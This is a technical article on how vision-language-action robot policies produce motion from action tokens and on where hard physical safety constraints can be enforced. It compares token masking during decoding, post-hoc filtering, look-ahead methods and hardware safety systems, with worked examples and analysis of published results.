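# Hard Physical Safety Constraints for Robot Policies That Output Action Tokens

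## How a robot policy turns tokens into motion

A robot policy is a program that takes in a robot's sensor data and outputs what the robot should do next. Developers now build many policies from vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Further training on recordings of robots at work turns such a network into a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the name to RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model.

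RT-2 produced movements the way a language model produces words. A language model computes a probability for each symbol, or token, in a fixed vocabulary, picks one, and repeats. In a VLA like RT-2, some of these are action tokens, each standing for all or part of a robot movement. Training raises the probability of tokens that match what human demonstrators did in similar scenes, but it adds no rule about people, walls or forces. If the model picks "five centimetres forward" when someone's hand is four centimetres ahead, the robot moves into the hand.

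A limit that the robot must never cross therefore has to be added, and roboticists disagree about where. One proposal is to block forbidden tokens while the model is generating. Another is to let the model finish and then correct the numerical command. Safety engineers in industry tend to leave the policy unchanged and add a separate system that can stop the robot, while some researchers would rather build the limit into the policy itself. Which of these methods can be used depends on how the policy produces motion.

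### From camera image to motor

Suppose a robot arm at a table is instructed to put a cup on a shelf. At the start of a control cycle, the policy receives the latest camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. The network converts these inputs into internal vectors and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the input, and computes the probabilities again for the next position. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore the product p(T₁ | o) × p(T₂ | T₁, o) × …, where o is the observation and each factor depends on the tokens already chosen.

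When the sequence is complete, a detokenizer turns it back into numbers. For a single arm there are often seven per time step: three for the displacement of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Most manipulation policies produce several steps at once, called an action chunk, and the robot executes all or part of the chunk before running the policy again. The policies in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) execute each chunk "open loop", which means that no new camera image can alter it once it has begun. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) uses one-second chunks. For a two-armed robot with 14 numbers per step at 50 steps a second, that makes 700 numbers from one run of the network. Kadam and Parsa note that most navigation policies still predict a single step at a time. Checking a single step for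 safety is easier than checking a second of motion in advance.

The numbers are only targets. A low-level controller, conventional software that typically runs hundreds of times a second or more, works out which joint angles would put the hand at the target and adjusts the motor currents until the measured angles match. It does this whether or not the target is sensible. The controller also determines how much force the robot applies, which most policies' tokens do not specify. If the target lies two centimetres inside a tabletop, the force on the table depends on how stiffly the controller corrects errors and how strong the motors are, so two robots that receive the same tokens can press with quite different forces.

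### One bin per dimension

RT-1 (a 2022 Google model with 35 million parameters), its successor RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA all used the simplest kind of tokenizer, which divides the range of each number into equal bins, usually 256, and gives each bin a token. RT-2 writes the bin numbers as text, so it outputs a string of integers. For its bins, OpenVLA reuses the 256 tokens that its underlying language model used least (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026, *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*).

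Yi and colleagues divide a number's range, from ℓ to u, into B bins of width Δ = (u − ℓ)/B. They assign a value a to bin 1 + ⌊(a − ℓ)/Δ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and assign values outside the range to the nearest end bin. The detokenizer decodes bin z as the bin's centre, ℓ + (z − ½)Δ.

Now suppose that the number is the hand's forward displacement in one step and that 256 bins cover −5 to +5 cm. Each bin is then 10/256 cm wide, about 0.4 mm. A demonstrated step of 1.20 cm falls in bin 159 and comes back as 1.19 cm, and rounding never costs more than 0.2 mm. The highest bin decodes to 4.98 cm. The model has no token for a longer step, so no weights, camera image or instruction can make it command one along that axis. (The limit holds per axis. A step with all three displacements at their maximum covers about 8.6 cm along the diagonal.)

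The token vocabulary itself sets a hard limit on the motion commanded at each step, but it doesn't limit the hand's position. At five steps a second, twenty steps in the highest bin move the hand 99.6 cm in four seconds. Every token in that sequence is valid, yet the hand may have left the table or reached a person standing half a metre away.

How far this objection applies depends on where the movements are measured from. In the example, each step starts from where the last one ended. Yi and colleagues measure every target in a chunk from the hand's pose at the start of that chunk. With the same bins, a whole chunk could then move the hand at most 5 cm forward, so covering the metre would take about twenty chunks rather than twenty steps. Other policies output absolute positions in the robot's own frame of reference, so the range of the bins defines a box that the target cannot leave. This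 is a useful workspace limit, but it covers only the hand and not the elbow, the object in the gripper or a person who reaches into the box. One project may use more than one convention. *LabVLA* (2026), a policy for laboratory robots with a continuous output, learns absolute actions in its general training and step-to-step changes when its developers adapt it to particular tasks. An assessor who reads "actions limited to ±5 cm" therefore needs to know where the 5 cm is measured from.

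The range itself is also questionable as a safety limit, because developers usually take it from the training data. Pertsch and colleagues describe the standard recipe as dividing the dataset's range of values into equal bins, and many implementations cut off the extremes first. The resulting 5 cm reflects how fast the demonstrators happened to move, not the distance at which a person could still get out of the way.

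### FAST: compress the movement first

Binning produces one token for every number at every time step, and policies that use it train poorly at high control rates. To show why, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, Berkeley and Stanford trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points, varying only how finely they sampled the curve, from 25 to 800 steps. With binned tokens, the error rose steeply as the sampling became finer, until the model just repeated its first value. When neighbouring steps are nearly identical, copying the last token is almost always a good guess, so the model learns little else. On real robots, policies that used bins made no progress at clearing a table at 20 steps a second or folding a shirt at 50.

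Their remedy, FAST, uses a technique from image compression. In a one-dimensional example small enough to work by hand, the demonstrator moves 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm in four successive steps.

FAST first normalises the values so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data map to −1 and +1. If those percentiles are −5 and +5 cm, the steps become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

The discrete cosine transform then rewrites the series of values as a sum of cosine waves, ranging from a flat line to a rapid wobble. It turns the four steps into the coefficients 1.00, −0.45, 0.00 and −0.03. The first gives the average level and the second the overall slope. The last two are close to zero because the values hardly wobble.

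The algorithm then multiplies the coefficients by a scale, 10 by default, and rounds to whole numbers: 10, −4, 0, 0. The rounding loses information. Running the transform backwards from these integers gives steps of 1.2, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.8 cm. The total is still 10 cm, but the first and last steps are each about 2 mm off.

Finally, FAST arranges the integers in a single sequence, with those for the slow waves of all dimensions before those for the fast waves, and applies byte-pair encoding. This method, also used in language models, merges frequent combinations into single tokens, so a long run of zeros takes only a few tokens. The default vocabulary has 1,024 entries.

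The savings grow with the control rate. For one second of motion in a dataset recorded at 5 steps a second, Pertsch and colleagues report 35 tokens with binning and 20 with FAST. For shirt folding, recorded at a higher rate, the count drops from 700 to 53. They also combined FAST with their company's π0 model. The resulting policy matched the original π0, which outputs continuous values, on real manipulation tasks including laundry folding. It needed a fifth of the training compute but took longer to produce each chunk.

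FAST, however, lacks two properties of binned tokens that help with safety. First, a binned token can be looked up to find one displacement at one moment. A FAST token represents a handful of wave coefficients, each of which shapes the entire chunk, so the length of any one step is unknown until the other tokens are in. Second, FAST has no built-in cap on step length. In the example, the integers 20, 0, 0, 0 decode to four steps of exactly 5 cm, the top of the normal range, and the −4 from before was an ordinary slope. When the two are combined as 20, −4, 0, 0, the last two steps are 5.5 and 6.3 cm. Developers can clip the result afterwards, but the limit is then a check on the decoded command rather than a property of the vocabulary. A separate problem is that some FAST sequences do not decode into a chunk at all.

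### Learned codebooks

A newer family of tokenizers uses neural networks to learn the code. An encoder network compresses a chunk into a few vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook. The entry's number is the token. A decoder network, trained together with the encoder, turns the entries back into a chunk.

*ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tokenizer that uses residual vector quantization, in which one codebook entry approximates a vector, another approximates the remaining error, and the decoder works from their sum. The tokenizer packs eight time steps into 16 tokens, whereas binning a seven-number command at each of those steps would need 56. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains its decoder on truncated sequences as well as full ones, so that the first token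 alone yields a rough version of the whole movement and later tokens refine it. Unlike FAST, both designs decode every possible token sequence to some complete chunk, so the robot always gets a command.

It is harder to tell whether the decoded motion is acceptable than with either older method. No simple formula converts a codebook number to centimetres, because the mapping is contained in the decoder's weights. One can run the decoder and inspect its output, but one cannot tell from a token alone what it will do in combination with the others.

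Compression also alters movements in a way that average error figures don't show. Lian and colleagues point out that the difference between two demonstrations, after encoding and decoding, equals the original difference plus the difference between the two reconstruction errors. When the original difference is small, the added term can shrink or even reverse it. If a demonstrator swings the hand a few millimetres wider than usual to clear a glass, the policy may predict exactly the right tokens for that swing, and the decoder may still return the ordinary path. The tokenized copy of a demonstration may therefore violate a clearance that the original respected.

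### Which policies execute their tokens

All of this matters for constrained decoding only if the robot acts on the tokens, and in most leading models of 2026 it does not. Constrained decoding changes token probabilities during generation so that the model cannot choose a forbidden output.

The alternative is a continuous action head, a part of the network that outputs real numbers directly. The simplest version uses regression, which trains the head to minimise its average error. With squared error, the head's output tends towards the mean of the demonstrated actions, and Yi and colleagues observe that this mean may not be a movement anybody demonstrated. If half of the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the obstacle.

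Flow matching avoids that. During training, the head receives a mixture of a demonstrated chunk A and random noise ε, τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1. It learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time it starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction in a few small steps; *LabVLA* uses ten. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so the head can go left or right without averaging the two. The head never produces a list of options with probabilities, so a safety constraint cannot work by removing unsafe options from such a list.

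Kadam and Parsa call flow matching "the current default in frontier systems" and list π0 and π0.5, both from Physical Intelligence, among the models that use it. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes a model that also generates motion by flow matching rather than from language-like tokens.

Many of these systems still use action tokens as a training aid. Learning to predict tokens is efficient, and it disturbs the knowledge in the vision-language model less than attaching a continuous head does, for reasons that *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) reviews. So developers train the large network on tokens and have a smaller one, the action expert, produce the movement. π0.5 used tokens in pretraining and added a flow-matching expert afterwards. *LabVLA* did the same with FAST tokens, on the grounds that tokens alone lose the smoothness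 that laboratory work requires. Liu and colleagues explain that policies trained on both signals together discard the token probabilities at run time, and the expert generates the chunk from the large network's internal state. Even a perfect token mask would therefore not change the motion of such a policy. π0.5 does write out a short subtask in words before it acts, and one could constrain those words, but a rule about the phrase "pick up the cup" would not constrain the path of the elbow.

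Outsiders cannot tell from the sources cited here whether Google DeepMind's robot models produce action tokens that a mask could act on. In July 2026 the company released Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that controls whole humanoids (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the successor, released in November, as the company's most capable VLA. The model card for the version that runs on the robot itself, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), gives the output as "Robot actions as numerical values", which could describe either the output of a continuous head or decoded tokens. For the original Gemini Robotics, Kadam and Parsa found a vision-language network in the cloud and an action decoder on the robot, with no description of how the two connect.

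Most policies that do execute tokens are now research models, and they perform well. ActionPiece, which uses a four-billion-parameter vision-language model to generate tokens one after another, completes 94.8% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and 68.8% in a version with disturbances absent from its training. Yi and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Amazon, have most directly challenged the consensus in favor of continuous outputs. They attached discrete and continuous heads to the same backbone and compared them in simulation and on real robots. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, a multi-step discrete head succeeded in 53.9% of trials and its continuous counterpart in 52.7%. The discrete head achieved this with plain bins, so the loss of precision that had put many developers off tokens was not the bottleneck.

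If developers act on that result, constrained decoding will apply to more policies than it does today, but it will need some redesign. The best discrete head in the comparison fills all token positions at once, rather than from left to right, and then revises them over several rounds. Within a round, it draws each position independently, so a mask on one position cannot take into account the tokens being drawn at the others.

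*Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its policies generate 16 candidate chunks with a flow-matching head, convert each into FAST-style tokens, and execute the one to which the vision-language model assigns the highest average log-probability. On real robots, this raised success by about 17 percentage points over taking a single sample. The score measures how closely a movement resembles the demonstrations, so if all 16 candidates break a limit, the procedure will still pick one. This step seems a natural place to add a safety check, because the candidates are complete movements and none has run yet.

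### Hard constraints and where to attach them

A hard constraint is a limit that must hold at every moment. To state one precisely, engineers use a state x that contains the robot's joint positions and speeds and whatever matters in the surroundings, such as the position of a person or the force at a contact. The safe set S contains every state in which the limit holds. Often a single function h defines this set, S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. For example, h might be the distance between the hand and the nearest person minus 20 cm. The constraint is then that x(t) is in S for all t.

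With a soft constraint, the developer instead trains the policy to maximise task success minus λ times the amount of violation. A larger λ makes violations rarer, but they can still be frequent. A policy that respects a limit in 99.9% of its decisions and decides five times a second will break it about 144 times in an eight-hour shift.

No fixed vocabulary can keep the robot inside a safe set, because which actions are forbidden depends on where the robot is. In the binning example, suppose a wall stands 30 cm in front of the hand's starting point, so that S contains all positions up to 30 cm. With the hand at 20 cm, all 256 forward bins are acceptable. At 27 cm, only steps up to 3 cm are acceptable, which rules out the top 51 bins. Enforcing the limit therefore requires the correct current state. Within a chunk, it also requires a prediction, because the bins allowed at the second step depend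 on where the first step ends.

Because of its momentum, a hand moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² travels another 10 cm before it stops. At 25 cm, it is still inside S but certain to leave it. A usable safe set therefore has to exclude states like this one, where no command can prevent the violation, and calculating that set requires a model of how the robot moves.

A developer can attach such a limit at four points along the path from data to motor, the earliest of which is training. Poria and colleagues cite reinforcement learning that constrains a VLA's actions while preserving its general performance. This approach works for any kind of policy and adds nothing to the control cycle, but it yields a soft constraint unless the network's structure rules out violations.

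During decoding, a mask can remove a token before the model selects it, and the model can then continue with the best remaining option. Masking only works if the robot executes the decoded tokens, which excludes π0, π0.5 and related models. It also requires predicting what each token will make the robot do, which is easy for bins and hard for other kinds of token.

The decoded command is a list of numbers, whichever kind of policy produced it. A component that runs after decoding can check the numbers against the safe set and change or reject them, but it can't access the model's other options unless it samples the policy again.

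The last level is the machine's own safety system, in which hardware and certified software enforce limits on speed, force or separation independently of the policy, usually by stopping the robot. Google DeepMind's model card recommends safeguards at several of these levels. It recommends low-level controllers for collision-free planning, balance and force control, functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware, and a reasoning model above the VLA for what it calls semantic safety. Parada reports that the reasoning model released with Gemini Robotics 2 can bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, but that stop depends on a neural network detecting the person. A laser scanner wired to the motors' power supply can stop the robot when anything breaks its beam, without having to recognize a person.

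## The case for blocking unsafe tokens during decoding

Programmers routinely use constrained decoding to make language models produce valid code or well-formed data. At each position, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and sets the probability of the rest to zero. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath et al., 2025) applies the same idea to rules about where a robot may go. Its policies steer a mobile robot through simulated homes by picking one action at each step from a short list that includes moving forward or back, turning, and ending the episode. One token therefore stands for a complete movement of known size, so its effect is very easy to predict.

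### The objection to filtering afterwards

The usual alternative is to check the action the policy chooses and replace it if it would break the rule. Kapoor and colleagues make two objections, the first of which is that the replacement ignores the probabilities the policy gave to the other actions. For example, a policy might give 50% to moving forward, 45% to turning left towards a doorway and 5% to turning right, with a forbidden area straight ahead. A filter that replaces every unsafe choice with a fixed safe move, such as a right turn, will turn right 55% of the time, although the policy rated left far above right. Masking removes "forward" and rescales the rest, which gives 90% left and 10% right.

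Their other objection is that filtering can make the model's history inaccurate. If the model generates "forward" and the filter makes the robot turn instead, the history contains a move that never happened, and the model bases its later predictions on it. With masking, the robot executes the token the model generated.

Both objections apply to a crude filter, but a better design can avoid them. A filter could keep sampling from the policy until it gets a permitted move. When each action is a single token, this produces exactly the 90/10 split above. The filter could also write the executed move into the model's history. Masking's advantage comes mainly from access to the model's other options, which a filter also has if it can query the policy again.

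Kapoor and colleagues state their goal as a distribution over whole action sequences:

Q(a) = π(a) · 1[a satisfies φ] / Σ π(a′) · 1[a′ satisfies φ]

Here π(a) is the probability that the unmodified policy gives to the sequence a, and φ is the rule. The term 1[…] equals one if the robot's predicted path satisfies the rule and zero if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all possible sequences. Q is the policy conditioned on satisfying the rule, so it gives zero probability to every sequence that breaks the rule and keeps the relative probabilities of the others.

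### Writing the rule down

Kapoor and colleagues write φ in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. Its simplest statements, such as "the distance to the stairs is greater than zero", compare a quantity with a threshold. Larger rules combine these statements using "and", "or", "not" and three time operators. G[a,b] means "always between times a and b", F[a,b] means "at least once between times a and b", and φ U ψ means "φ holds until ψ becomes true". For example, "reach a charger within 60 steps" is written F[0,60](at charger).

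In STL, each path also has a number called robustness, written ρ, which is positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of ρ is the margin. For "distance greater than c", ρ is the distance minus c. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over the time interval, and "at least once" takes the maximum. If a robot's distances from a forbidden region over four steps are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 m, the rule "always stay outside" has robustness 0.2, the smallest distance. The rule "at some point be more than 0.7 m away" has robustness 0.1, because the largest distance, 0.8 m at the first step, exceeds 0.7 m by 0.1 m.

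*SafeDec* handles only rules that a robot breaks at an identifiable moment, so it does not cover requirements that the robot eventually do something. Kapoor and colleagues tested four rules: always avoid certain regions, always stay within permitted regions (a geofence), stay out of one region until after visiting another, and never re-enter a region after leaving it. The last two depend on where the robot has been, so no fixed limit on position can express them.

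### Hard masks and soft weights

Before choosing an action, the model gives each action i a score zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). *SafeDec* intervenes just before the softmax. For each candidate action, it predicts the robot's next state with a simple motion model that treats the robot as a point that moves along its heading and can turn on the spot. It then evaluates φ on the path so far plus the predicted state.

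Hard constrained decoding, the strict version, sets zᵢ to minus infinity whenever the extended path violates φ. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the model cannot select that action.

The soft version, robustness constrained decoding, adds a bonus that grows with the safety margin rᵢ, the robustness of the extended path:

z̃ᵢ = zᵢ + β · exp(α · rᵢ)

Here α controls how sharply the bonus rises with the margin, and β sets its overall weight against the model's own score.

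Suppose the logits are 2 for forward, 1 for left and 0 for right. Softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The robot stands 10 cm from a forbidden region and a forward move covers 20 cm, so the margin is −0.1 m for forward and +0.1 m for either turn. The hard mask changes the probabilities to 0%, 73% and 27%. The soft version with α = 10 and β = 1 gives 16%, 61% and 23%, so the robot still drives into the region about one time in six.

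Kapoor and colleagues leave that possibility in deliberately. Their motion model is approximate, so a move that looks slightly unsafe may be fine, and a policy that can never take it may get stuck. But because the bonus is never negative, the method is weaker when even the safe moves have margins close to zero, which is where it matters most. Those moves receive a bonus of about β, while a forbidden move receives between zero and β. If the model scores the forbidden move more than β above the safe ones, it still ranks first, however large the violation would be. According to the lay summary of *SafeDec* on the ICML conference website, the softer version "provides a better balance between safety and completing the task", but only the strict version enforces a hard constraint as defined above.

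### What the mask achieved in simulation

Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions on three transformer policies for navigation. SPOC learned by imitating shortest paths, while PoliFormer and Flare also learned by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). The policies followed instructions such as "find a mug" in computer-generated homes. The forbidden and permitted regions were random, so the unmodified policies had no information about them. For comparison, the researchers also tested a Simplex-style filter, which switches to a default move, such as turning on the spot, when it predicts a violation. Each combination of policy, rule and method ran for 200 episodes.

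The table gives percentages averaged over the three policies. It has no rule-keeping columns for filtering and hard masking because the policies never broke the rule under either method.

| Rule | Unmodified: rule kept | Unmodified: success | Filtering: success | Hard mask: success | Soft weights: rule kept | Soft weights: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid regions | 74.8 | 82.3 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 87.8 | 80.7 |
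| Visit in order | 73.0 | 80.7 | 68.8 | 72.0 | 91.7 | 77.5 |
| No return | 82.7 | 79.8 | 69.7 | 72.3 | 95.3 | 77.2 |
| Geofence | 73.0 | 81.3 | 68.7 | 72.2 | 87.0 | 76.3 |

Hard masking and filtering perform equally well on safety because both remove every move that the motion model predicts will break the rule, so the case for masking rests on task success. Across the twelve pairings of policy and rule, masking's success rate is 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher than filtering's. (Kapoor and colleagues give the range as 0.5 to 3 in their text, but their tables contain gaps of 4.5 and 5.) With 200 episodes and a success rate near 72%, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or about 3 points, for one rate and about 4.5 points for the difference between two, so none of the twelve gaps is large enough on its own to rule out chance.

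Still, masking had a higher success rate than filtering in all twelve comparisons. The difference averages 2.8 points over 2,400 episodes per method, a little over twice the standard error of 1.3 expected if the comparisons were independent. They probably aren't quite independent, since the same three policies recur. The advantage is probably real but small. On average, filtering lowers the success rate by 10.4 points compared with the unmodified policy and masking lowers it by 7.6, so masking recovers about a quarter of the loss. The filter in these comparisons turns the robot in place when it rejects an action, rather than taking another option from the policy.

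The soft version lowers success less but breaks the rule in 4% to 20% of episodes, depending on the policy and the rule. With Flare and the avoidance rule, it raised compliance only from 75.5% to 83%. As β increased, PoliFormer's safety and success both improved until β reached 10, after which success fell. With Flare, success fell whenever safety improved.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the effect of an inaccurate motion model by adding random errors to every step, typically 1 cm in position and 1° in heading, or 5% and 3.3% of a normal move. Compliance fell for all three policies. They call the drop relatively small, but show it only in a chart, without figures. This suggests ordinary robustness, but a hard constraint that 1 cm errors can break needs a wider margin around each region.

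Kapoor and colleagues also applied *SafeDec* to SafeVLA, a policy whose training penalised unsafe behaviour, on a benchmark whose cost metric counts safety violations involving fragile and dangerous objects. SafeVLA alone had an average cost of 0.205 and succeeded in 86.5% of episodes. Adding the hard mask cut the cost to 0.015 and success to 82%, while the soft version gave 0.060 and 86%. With Flare, the hard mask reduced the cost only from 0.192 to 0.115. The mask did not bring either policy's cost to zero. It enforces an STL formula that Kapoor and colleagues wrote to match the benchmark's definition of harm, and evidently the match is imperfect or the predictions sometimes fail.

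In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in task success with the soft method. They adapted it for comparison with their own decoder, which also considers whether the robot can still finish safely, and tested it on six combinations of task and policy. Its safety cost was 36% to 88% lower than the unmodified policy's, but success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points. This is not a strict replication because they changed the selection rule.

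### Masking step by step is not conditioning

*SafeDec*'s stated target is Q, the policy conditioned on the rule. Masking one token at a time produces a different distribution, which can be far from Q.

For example, a model might give token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. If it then samples without a mask, it obeys the rule 1% of the time after A and always after B. Safe sequences that start with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Conditioning on the rule therefore picks B with probability 0.1/0.109, or about 92%. A mask leaves A in because A itself doesn't break the rule, so the model picks A 90% of the time. After A, the mask has to force the model along continuations it gave a very low probability.

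The masked robot still obeys the rule in this example, as long as a safe continuation is available at every step. But it loses fidelity to the model, which was the main argument for masking. In 90% of runs, the robot does something that the policy would have done in only 1% of runs.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction as a theorem. Write h(s) for the probability that the model, continuing freely from the partial sequence s, ends up satisfying the constraint. The conditional probability of the next token v is then

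p(v | s, constraint) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

where sv is the sequence s extended by v. A mask replaces h(sv) by one if v is admissible and by zero if it isn't, then rescales. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the distortion with strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. There are 17 valid strings, and a model with no preferences should produce each with probability 1/17. Under masking, it produces 00000 half of the time, because the first digit is 0 half of the time and the mask dictates the rest. Computing h exactly means summing over all possible futures, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical.

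*SafeDec* can also admit a move after which every continuation breaks the rule, because it checks only whether the path has broken the rule so far. A grammar mask for text is stricter and admits a token only if some valid completion exists. The gap hardly matters for the robots in the experiment, because a point that can always turn on the spot can always avoid entering a region. The hand from the previous section travels another 10 cm while braking, so it cannot always avoid entering one.

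Planning experiments show most clearly how much worse masking can perform than conditioning. In *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun et al., 2026), a language model wrote household plans from symbolic actions such as "open the dishwasher", under rules such as requiring a container to be open before the robot puts something in it. The paper compared a mask with methods that estimate h, using the same rules and eight-billion-parameter model. In one set of 342 simulated tasks, the mask achieved 81.7% success, slightly less than a search through the permitted plans without a language model (83.8%). Estimating h raised success to 90.7%, even with a crude estimate that treats all continuations as equally likely under the language model. In another set of tasks, where the rules left little room for choice, the mask did about as well as the estimates.

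Yidou-Weng and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm, where all 60 plans obeyed the rules and the robot completed 51 of the tasks. Without constraints, 3 of the 60 plans were valid. Conventional perception and grasping software moved the arm, so the constraint affected the order of the actions but not the path of the hand.

### Looking ahead with a second policy

In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) criticise *SafeDec* for looking only one step ahead. That is enough to tell whether a robot is about to enter a forbidden room, but not enough for a rule like "reach a charger within 60 steps", because no single move breaks that rule until the robot can no longer reach the charger in time.

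Their solution is a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. For each candidate move, the program simulates making that move and then following the second policy until the deadline. If the complete path satisfies the STL formula, the program adds the move to the permitted set. For example, if the robot needs 30 more moves to reach the charger and has 31 left, a step towards the charger passes because the robot then needs 29 moves and has 30 left. A step away fails because the robot then needs 31 moves and has only 30 left.

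Yüksel and Aksaray then derive a closed-form expression for the distribution that stays closest to the original policy while giving all of its probability to permitted moves. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Each permitted move gets its original probability divided by the total original probability of all permitted moves. *SafeDec*'s hard mask performs the same operation but uses a different test to decide which moves are permitted.

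The improved test also ensures that the robot has a permitted move at every step until the deadline, provided that the second policy can satisfy the rule from the starting point and the motion model matches the real robot exactly. Under these conditions, the second policy's first move is permitted. Every permitted move leads to a state from which the second policy can still satisfy the rule, so its next move is permitted too. If the model is inexact and the permitted set becomes empty, the program hands control to the second policy.

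The researchers tested the method on the same three navigation policies, again in simulation. The robot's main task was to find a laptop, and the rule required it to visit three regions within 180 steps and keep out of two others. In 200 runs per combination, the unmodified policies, which had no information about the rule, never satisfied it. With the method, all runs did. The effect on the main task varied widely and depended partly on how the researchers had trained the second policy. SPOC's success in finding the laptop fell from 81.5% to 71.5% with one training method and to 59% with another. For the version of Flare they used, success fell from 100% to 99% and 95.5%, respectively.

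The method leaves the large policy unchanged, but someone has to produce the second policy for each rule, with a map of the building. Yüksel and Aksaray used reinforcement learning for this. The look-ahead prevents dead ends, but it doesn't reproduce Q, so the problem of tokens A and B remains. If the second policy can find a safe way onward from A, then A stays permitted and keeps its 90%, however unlikely the original policy was to take that way.

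### A mask on a surgical robot

ArthroCut, a research system that cuts bone for knee replacements, is probably the most consequential robot with a token mask. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters on recordings of 21 operations. The model outputs the commands "move", "align" and "cut", each with binned parameters. During both training and use, a mask blocks commands that make no sense in the current state, such as "cut" before a valid "align", and parameter values that conflict with the robot's state or the surgical plan.

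Masking suits this design well because each token is a step in a procedure, the rule concerns the order of the steps, and a short program can check the rule without predicting any motion. The design is closer to the symbolic plans of Yidou-Weng and colleagues than to the displacement tokens of an arm policy like OpenVLA.

Lu and colleagues performed the six standard cuts seven times on a test bench with artificial bone. They counted a cut as successful if its surface was on average within 1.5 mm of the plan. Four of the cuts succeeded in all seven runs, and the tibial and posterior chamfer cuts succeeded in four runs each, for a total of 36 of 42, or 86%. If a run counted as successful only when all six cuts succeeded, at most four of the seven runs would pass.

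These results don't show what the mask contributes. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of removing two kinds of input, the scans from before the operation and the live measurements during it, but not the mask. Without either, success was 5%. According to the results captions, all competing methods used the same grammar and constraints. If so, the mask cannot explain why ArthroCut did better than a retrained OpenVLA, which managed 8 of 42 cuts. But the paper describes one baseline as having no safety masks, and Lu and colleagues credit the masks with part of the improvement. They report accuracy, path length and time, but not how often the model tried to cut too early, which one would need to know to judge the rule.

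### From a few moves to an arm

The mask checks one token at a time, but in policies for arms a single token doesn't specify a complete movement. With binned tokens, the model first chooses the hand's forward displacement x, then its sideways displacement y, its vertical displacement z, and its rotations. After only the x token, the hand's next position can't yet be predicted and checked against the rule.

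Postponing the check until the position is complete doesn't help. Suppose a vase occupies the space from 4 to 6 cm ahead of the hand and from 6 cm on its left to 6 cm on its right, and is too tall to clear in one step. The bins run from −5 to +5 cm on each axis. If the model picks x = +5 cm, every possible y token puts the hand in the vase, so a mask applied after that has no safe option left. The mask therefore has to check at the x token whether any combination of y and z would be safe, and with 256 bins per axis there are nearly 17 million combinations of the three. Geometry can shorten the search. For a box-shaped workspace aligned with the axes, each token can have an independent limit, but such a box doesn't protect the vase. Even when the search finds a narrow way past an obstacle, the model may have given it a tiny probability, which is the same problem as with token A.

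FAST tokens are even harder to mask, because each one affects the whole chunk. In the previous section's four-step example, the first integer, 10, is enough to determine that the hand ends up 10 cm further forward, because the other waves add up to zero over the chunk. But the route depends on the other integers too. Changing the third from 0 to 10 would put the hand 2.5 cm further ahead after the first step and 2.5 cm further back after the third. When actions are step-to-step displacements, a mask could therefore check the end point early, but not whether the hand will hit something on the way.

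An experiment on a real arm shows how much the early tokens matter. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) forced selected tokens into the output of π0-FAST and let the model complete the chunk. They placed four blocks around a bowl, gave an instruction that didn't say which block to take, and inserted tokens for moving towards one of them. The arm took the intended block in 38% of trials with one forced token and in every trial with two. Forcing two tokens later in the sequence had less influence on direction. So by the time there are enough tokens to calculate the path, the arm's direction is largely set, and masking the remaining tokens can only adjust the details.

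The same experiment gives some support for masking, because π0-FAST recovered after tokens it would not have chosen and usually went on to pick up a block. When seven users steered it with a keyboard, success at putting a banana in a drawer and closing the drawer rose from 10% to 72.5%. However, those users were supplying helpful directions, whereas a mask only removes options.

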